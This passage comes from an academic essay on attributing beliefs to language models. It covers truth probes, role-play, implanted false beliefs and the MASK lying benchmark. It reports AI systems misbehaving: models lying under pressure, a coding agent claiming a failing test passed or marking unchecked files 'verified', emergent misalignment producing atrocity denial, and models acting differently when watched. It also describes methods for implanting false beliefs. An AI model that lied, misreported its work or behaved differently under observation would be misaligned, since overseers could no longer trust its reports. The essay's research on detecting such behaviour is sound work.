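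The training doesn't guarantee that the verbalizer's descriptions mean what they would in ordinary English, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor could share a private code. The tests with paraphrases and translations make that unlikely, as does the fact that the verbalizer begins as a copy of a model fluent in English. These are good reasons to read its descriptions as English, but we had the same kind of reasons to read the original model's answers as English. A researcher who doubted this reading could examine the verbalizer's activations, but she would then need a way to interpret those.

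### New cases and training history

Testing a decoder on new cases is the best way to guard against it finding whatever its user is looking for. The flexible map in the mango experiment failed when the researchers tested it with names that were not in its training data. It had fitted the training examples without capturing anything general about the models.

Geiger and colleagues build their account of explanation around this. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm under some very contrived map, but they deny that pointing this out always explains much. If a child compares faces by the simple method, she should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she can't, we should conclude that her internal state represented sameness of faces at most. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which internal variables helped predict how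 a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, including cases where other ways of predicting its behaviour failed.

Researchers can test a truth probe on new cases only if they know the right answers. They can check whether a probe developed on statements about cities also works on statements about arithmetic, but they can't do the same for claims about whether a new economic policy will succeed or whether the model intends to deceive them. In those cases, they have to trust that the method will work because it has worked in many others.

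Training history can narrow the choice without relying on known right answers, but it may not favour truth. During pre-training, a model improves by predicting what people wrote. Tracking what the author of a text believed would often help with this more than tracking what was true, because authors write what they believe even when they are wrong. So on a teleological theory, the direction a probe finds might represent "what this writer would say". Later training on mathematics and code gives more weight to being right, because a program that doesn't work fails its tests whatever its author thought. A researcher who appeals to history therefore has to know which stage of training shaped the state, and current methods rarely show this.

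### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede's main objection would apply even to a probe that tracked truth perfectly. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. You accept a proposition when you treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not you believe it. For example, a site manager who believes a footbridge is probably safe may still plan the week's deliveries as though it were unsafe, because she doesn't want to risk it.

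Like belief, acceptance guides action, has to be fairly consistent, and occurs in every area of life, so an internal state could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and still be acceptance. But beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe is fine-grained enough to detect this difference, and they say it is unclear how anyone would design a dataset to train one that could.

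They conclude that researchers should begin with behaviour in many different settings. They take their model from neuroscience, where a 2017 paper by Krakauer and colleagues made a similar case. Weakly electric fish, for example, change their signals when they meet, to avoid jamming one another. Researchers studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish, and that signals from prey reached a much smaller area of the body. When they applied signals to a small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

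For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the prompts, the tools, the earlier conversation and even the training. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues showed, without needing to look inside the models, that long conversations can change what models say and do. The models gave their views on a question, then read about it or debated it. Afterwards, both their stated views and their related choices had shifted.

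The point about acceptance is correct, and most work on truth probes overlooks it by testing bare statements with nothing at stake. But a researcher could address it without relying on behaviour, by keeping the probe and varying the setting. With the footbridge chatbot, she could add a second inspection report that finds no crack, and separately change the user from a hiker to the driver of a heavy lorry carrying a fixed load that the bridge can bear. If the probe's reading for "The bridge can bear this load" changes with the report but not when only the stakes change, that is evidence of belief. If it changes with the stakes, the state looks more like acceptance.

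Researchers may already have seen something like acceptance inside models. In the New York experiment, an instruction to defer to the user shifted the internal measure towards New York more than a claim from an encyclopaedia did.

Behaviour alone would often leave the question open. If the chatbot becomes more cautious when a lorry is involved, it may have lowered its credence that the bridge is safe, or it may require a higher credence before it recommends crossing. The same ambiguity arose with models that decided which patients to screen. Friedman and Duede also admit that a model's stated belief may not be one it holds, and that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. They answer that many practical questions don't depend on what a model believes. This is true when we ask whether long conversations change a model's answers, but to tell whether a false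 answer was a lie, we need to know what the model believed.

I would therefore keep their demand for variety but drop the requirement that behavioural tests come first. Behaviour is the best source of hypotheses about what to look for inside, as it was with the fish. That does not mean behavioural tests have to be finished before internal ones begin, or that they should take precedence when the two conflict. Friedman and Duede allow that internal methods may produce important results, and deny only that these make the largest contribution.

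### Comparing the approaches

In favourable cases, internal evidence lets an observer identify a system's beliefs without knowing what its words mean, but she still has to decide whether a mismatch is the system's error or a sign that she has the content wrong. Each of the other approaches also requires an assumption to make that decision.

| Approach | What it assumes | What it can rule out | How it fails |
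|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | The system is mostly right, or makes mistakes we can understand, and its outputs show what it holds true | Interpretations that make it wrong for no reason | It mistakes guesses, imitation or flattery for belief |
| Public meanings | The system uses words as other speakers do | Strange readings of ordinary words | It treats an unusual use of a word as a false belief or a lie |
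| Choices | The system understands the options and has fairly stable goals | Beliefs that would make its choices senseless | Different beliefs, combined with different desires, predict the same choices |
| Internal states | The labels are right, the decoder is simple enough, and the tests cover normal conditions | Contents that the system has no information about or makes no use of | The probe tracks something that coincides with truth, or the decoder supplies what it seems to find |

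Two approaches can agree because they share an assumption. One example is the coding agent that wrote "verified" next to files it had only opened. Its manager could train a probe on sentences such as "This file is verified", labelling them true if the tests had passed. If the agent uses the word for any file it has opened, the probe may do badly and the agent's answers will look false, so the manager will seem to have two signs that the agent is confused about the tests. But both results depend on her own understanding of "verified". She would learn more by watching which files the agent tests again before a release, because its choice of files doesn't depend on what it means by the word.

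## What should be attributed when outputs and internal states disagree?

If someone asks a language model to answer as Charles Darwin, it may say that light waves travel through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Physicists gave up the aether about a century ago, and a truth probe trained on the model's activations may well mark the statement as false. An interpreter who relied on the probe would then attribute the opposite belief to the model from one who relied on its words. The disagreement has at least five possible explanations.

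| Explanation | What would be happening | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The model takes the statement to be false and wants the user to believe it | Change how easily the user could find out the truth |
| Pretence | The model takes the statement to be false and is playing a part | Tell it to drop the part, then ask again |
| Changed belief | The model now takes the statement to be true, and the probe has missed this | Set a task whose answer depends on the statement but doesn't mention it |
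| Changed meaning | The model is using a word in an unusual sense | See how it uses the word in other sentences |
| Faulty probe | The probe tracks something other than truth | Try statements for which truth and the other property come apart |

A changed meaning is easy to overlook. Victorian physicists often used "force" for what we now call energy. If a model imitating one of them writes that force can't be destroyed, a probe trained on modern sentences may classify the claim as false, though it is true in the sense the model is using. We could ask the model what happens to a stone's force when the stone hits the ground. If it answers that the force turns into heat, it is using "force" to mean energy.

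### Playing Darwin

Benjamin Sturgeon, David Demitri Africa and Sid Black deliberately produced this kind of conflict in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They chose 15 personas: ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that it would have rejected. Because all the statements are false, falsity can't explain a difference in how a persona affects the two groups.

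Prompts and example answers made Llama 3.3 70B speak in character but hardly changed how it represented truth. The researchers also trained the model in three ways:

- **Persona fine-tuning** used 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training** went further. The researchers wrote a short description of the persona's voice and outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted it, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.
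- **Emergent misalignment** is broad misbehaviour that results from narrow training. Here the narrow training was on bad medical advice, and it had nothing to do with historical personas.

They scaled the probe's readings so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. To test behaviour, they had the model assert a falsehood and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also tested whether it would reason from the falsehood when answering a further question.

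| Training | Shift in probe reading | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Pretence best explains the first row. The fine-tuned model passed 98.4 percent of checks on whether it had adopted its persona. It defended 64.9 percent of the claims that both the persona and modern science accept, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. But it often took back the persona's false beliefs while still speaking as the persona.

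Character training seems to have changed some of the model's beliefs. The trained model defended old errors, and it also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. We would have less reason to expect those denials from a model that only recited Darwin's opinions when prompted.

The figures for emergent misalignment cover different statements. The 0.28 shift in the probe's reading is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The model defended falsehoods 56 percent of the time and truths 35 percent of the time, but the 56 percent covers 13 categories, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany." The probe's reading for plain errors moved by only about 0.01, yet the model defended them at high rates too. How often it defends a claim is therefore poor evidence of what it believes about atrocities.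 The probe's readings are better evidence here because they moved much more for atrocity denial than for plain errors.

### Refitting the probe

Training can rotate a model's truth direction. Researchers measure the rotation with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. At layer 56 of Llama, the similarity between the old and new truth directions averaged 0.82 after persona fine-tuning and 0.40 after character training. It was 0.58 after emergent misalignment.

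A researcher who keeps the old probe after the model changes assumes that the probe's direction still means what it did, so she counts any movement along it as a change of belief. If she instead trains a new probe on the changed model, using ordinary statements about cities and vocabulary, she assumes the model's beliefs about those statements have stayed the same and lets the direction's meaning change. Davidson's interpreter faced the same problem with Kurt's words and beliefs.

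The scale matters as well as the direction. Suppose that before training, false statements score 0 on average, true ones score 10, and the claim about the aether scores 1. After training, false statements still average 0, but true ones average 4 and the claim scores 2. As a fraction of the distance from the false average to the true average, the claim starts at 0.1. After training, it is at 0.2 if we use the old averages and 0.5 if we use the new ones.

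Sturgeon and colleagues used several combinations of probe and scale to measure how far the persona's false beliefs had moved relative to the matched falsehoods in the character-trained models at layer 56. The old probe with its old scale gave 0.04, a new probe gave 0.201, and the old direction with a new scale gave 0.39. For emergent misalignment, the old probe gave the larger figure, 0.48 against 0.29 for atrocity denial. Every combination showed a shift towards truth, so the shift is probably real, but its size depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

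They also checked whether the new probe had only learned to recognise the kind of claim a persona would endorse. When they removed the direction that separates endorsed falsehoods from rejected ones, 61 percent of the shift in Llama remained.

The 0.124 in the table comes from layer 30, which may be a poor layer to probe. A probe trained on plain text did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 when the researchers tested it on statements in chat format. At layer 56, it ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time. The 0.201 is therefore the better estimate for character training.

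### Was the probe tracking truth?

The researchers supplied the false statements as messages from a user. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that this doesn't show whether the model would have made those statements itself. Sturgeon and colleagues found similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn, but the model still hadn't generated them itself.

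Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer questions in character, for example as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They then tested published probes on the answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 (0.5 is chance) at separating the personas' false answers from an ordinary assistant's true ones. But the false answers always followed an instruction to play a persona and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

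The researchers removed this clue by placing both answers after the same persona instruction. The score of one probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The probe now ranked most of the falsehoods as more honest than the truths.

They also tested whether the probes were detecting obedience rather than truth. Suppose a user asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. "(13)" is correct but disobeys the instruction, while "[11]" obeys it but is wrong. On questions like this, all but one of the published probes scored below chance. A truth probe trained on plain statements, much like the one in the Darwin experiment, scored 0.07, which means it nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the correct one. The same probe scored only about 0.6 on the personas' answers.

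This weakens the probe evidence from the Darwin experiment. A probe that is inaccurate on in-character answers might show little change even if the model's beliefs had changed. The case that the model is pretending after persona fine-tuning then depends more on its behaviour, especially its readiness to retract the persona's errors.

Von Klinski and colleagues built a better probe by adding training questions that the model was told to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 when true and false answers came after the same persona instruction. So even while Llama was playing a flat-earther, its activations differed between what it would normally say and what the flat-earther would say.

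That result fits pretence, but it doesn't rule out a changed belief. A person who has converted to flat-earthism still knows what astronomers say, and a good enough brain scan might detect that knowledge. To find out which view the model holds, we would need to see which one it uses when planning a flight from Sydney to Santiago.

The researchers avoid this question by defining a lie as any statement that contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. This definition helps a developer who wants to catch harmful falsehoods, whatever their cause. But it also counts a model as lying when it plays an ancient astronomer at the user's request, so a developer can't tell from the probe's alarm whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

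### Readings that reverse during a conversation

A probe's reading can also depend on the role a model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions about basic science to find a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B. After they told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, the direction marked false answers as factual and true ones as not factual. It had probably been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give.

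The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training, so that the new direction marked true answers as factual on opposite day too. When they replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the probe's readings had reversed by the end for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" but had hardly changed for questions about basic science.

The stable readings for science make it unlikely that the direction had changed its meaning altogether. The model might have changed its mind about consciousness, or it might have been playing a conscious machine. In another script, two AI systems argued for and against their own consciousness, and the readings began to oscillate after a few turns. This fits role-play better than repeated changes of mind, since someone reading a play aloud might represent each character's view in turn but would be unlikely to change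 their mind with every speech. Lampinen and colleagues also suspect role-play.

If they are right, a change in a probe's reading doesn't prove that the model's belief has changed. To check, a developer could tell the model that the fiction is over, ask the same questions again, and see whether the readings go back to what they were. If they do, the model was probably only playing a part.

### How deep is an implanted belief?

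Researchers can also try to make a model believe something false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how deeply the model believes the claim by checking whether it uses the claim in related tasks, still asserts it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents things it already knows.

In one case, the researchers tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They either put the claim in a persuasive prompt or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents written as if it were true. To test whether the model used the claim, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both methods usually worked on such tasks for claims of this kind, except the most absurd ones.

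An ordinary truth probe also marked as true most claims implanted by either method. But when the researchers told the models that someone had trained them on something false and asked what they actually believed, the trained models mostly kept the claim, while the prompted ones often gave it up.

The prompted models may have believed what they said, even though they dropped it when challenged. Someone who reads a surprising claim on one website may believe it and still drop it when a friend objects, because one website is weak evidence. The same could be true of a model that has the claim only from its prompt. We could compare how it responds to a challenge that offers good evidence and to one that only expresses doubt. A model that believed the claim should give it up more readily when shown evidence. If it drops the claim equally fast in both cases, it was probably just agreeing with whoever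 wrote last.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They found one that worked for most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended. But the direction may not indicate disbelief, because it seems to have partly tracked how normal a statement sounded. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

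It is sometimes unclear whether a model believes a claim implanted by training. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems. But when researchers asked it to find the mistakes in a passage stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. For predicting this model's behaviour, recording both facts is more useful than deciding which one shows its real belief.

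Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model, Qwen3 8B, to believe whatever appeared in a special part of its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from, since a model that writes "the provided facts say" is reporting a source instead of speaking for itself. On simple questions about claims the model had never seen in training, the share of responses showing belief rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 other claims.

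Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claims without mentioning the prompt, and the rate rose further. But the model could have earned the reward by learning not to mention the prompt, without any change in belief. They acknowledge that training against their own measure made the measure harder to trust.

For this reason the researchers also looked inside the models, using the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up during answers. These words came up often when the original model processed a false claim and rarely when the trained models did. This reading didn't affect the reward, so it is better evidence than the rewarded behaviour. But when a user pushed back, the trained model still gave up its claims more often than models trained on documents about a single claim.

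### Answers under pressure

A conflict between two of a model's own answers raises the same questions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead anyone:

1. Give the model a situation that encourages a particular false statement, such as writing a press release for an organisation with something to hide.
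2. In separate conversations, ask neutrally about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, add two indirect questions.
3. If the neutral answers agree, count them as the model's belief. If they don't, record that it has no belief.
4. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, count it as a lie.

Comparing a model's answers in the two settings separates lying from ignorance, since a model that is wrong in both has made an honest mistake. Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent. Models trained with more computing power got more facts right but were not more honest.

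Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. They tried to design situations that would produce this intention, but didn't test for it in each answer. They also left out prompts offering new evidence, which might have changed the model's belief. Still, the neutral answers come from other conversations, so they show what other instances believe, and the instance being tested may have come to believe something else.

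Smith and colleagues think many of these lies may be pretence. In one MASK situation, the model is given the role of a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that all the documents were secure, but surrounded the lie with stage directions about its rigid posture and professional calm. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

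MASK has no neutral questions for situations like the agent's because, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains, the prompt already supplies the facts. But the breach exists only in the prompt, so if the model takes the prompt to be fiction, it has no belief about a real breach that its output could contradict.

Ren and colleagues checked their method by later asking GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the researchers' labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This is good evidence that the model could tell its false statements from its true ones, but it doesn't show whether the model was lying or pretending, because an actor asked after a play would also say that the lines were untrue.

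Telling a model to stop roleplaying can show whether it was pretending or its belief had changed. After MASK prompts, Gemini nearly always gave its real identity when told "You can stop roleplaying now." But when Smith and colleagues used a plain prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they struggled to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the plain prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was being honest when it falsely said "I am Qwen."

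To distinguish a lie from pretence, an interpreter needs to vary whether the falsehood would fool anyone. Suppose a coding agent sees the login test fail and tells its manager that the test passed. The manager could run the same task many times, telling the agent in half of the runs that she can see the test log and in the other half that she can't. If the agent reports the failure when she can see the log and claims a pass when she can't, misreading the result is an unlikely explanation, because the result was the same every time. The agent could still be playing along because it thinks the situation is staged, so she should use tasks from its ordinary work.
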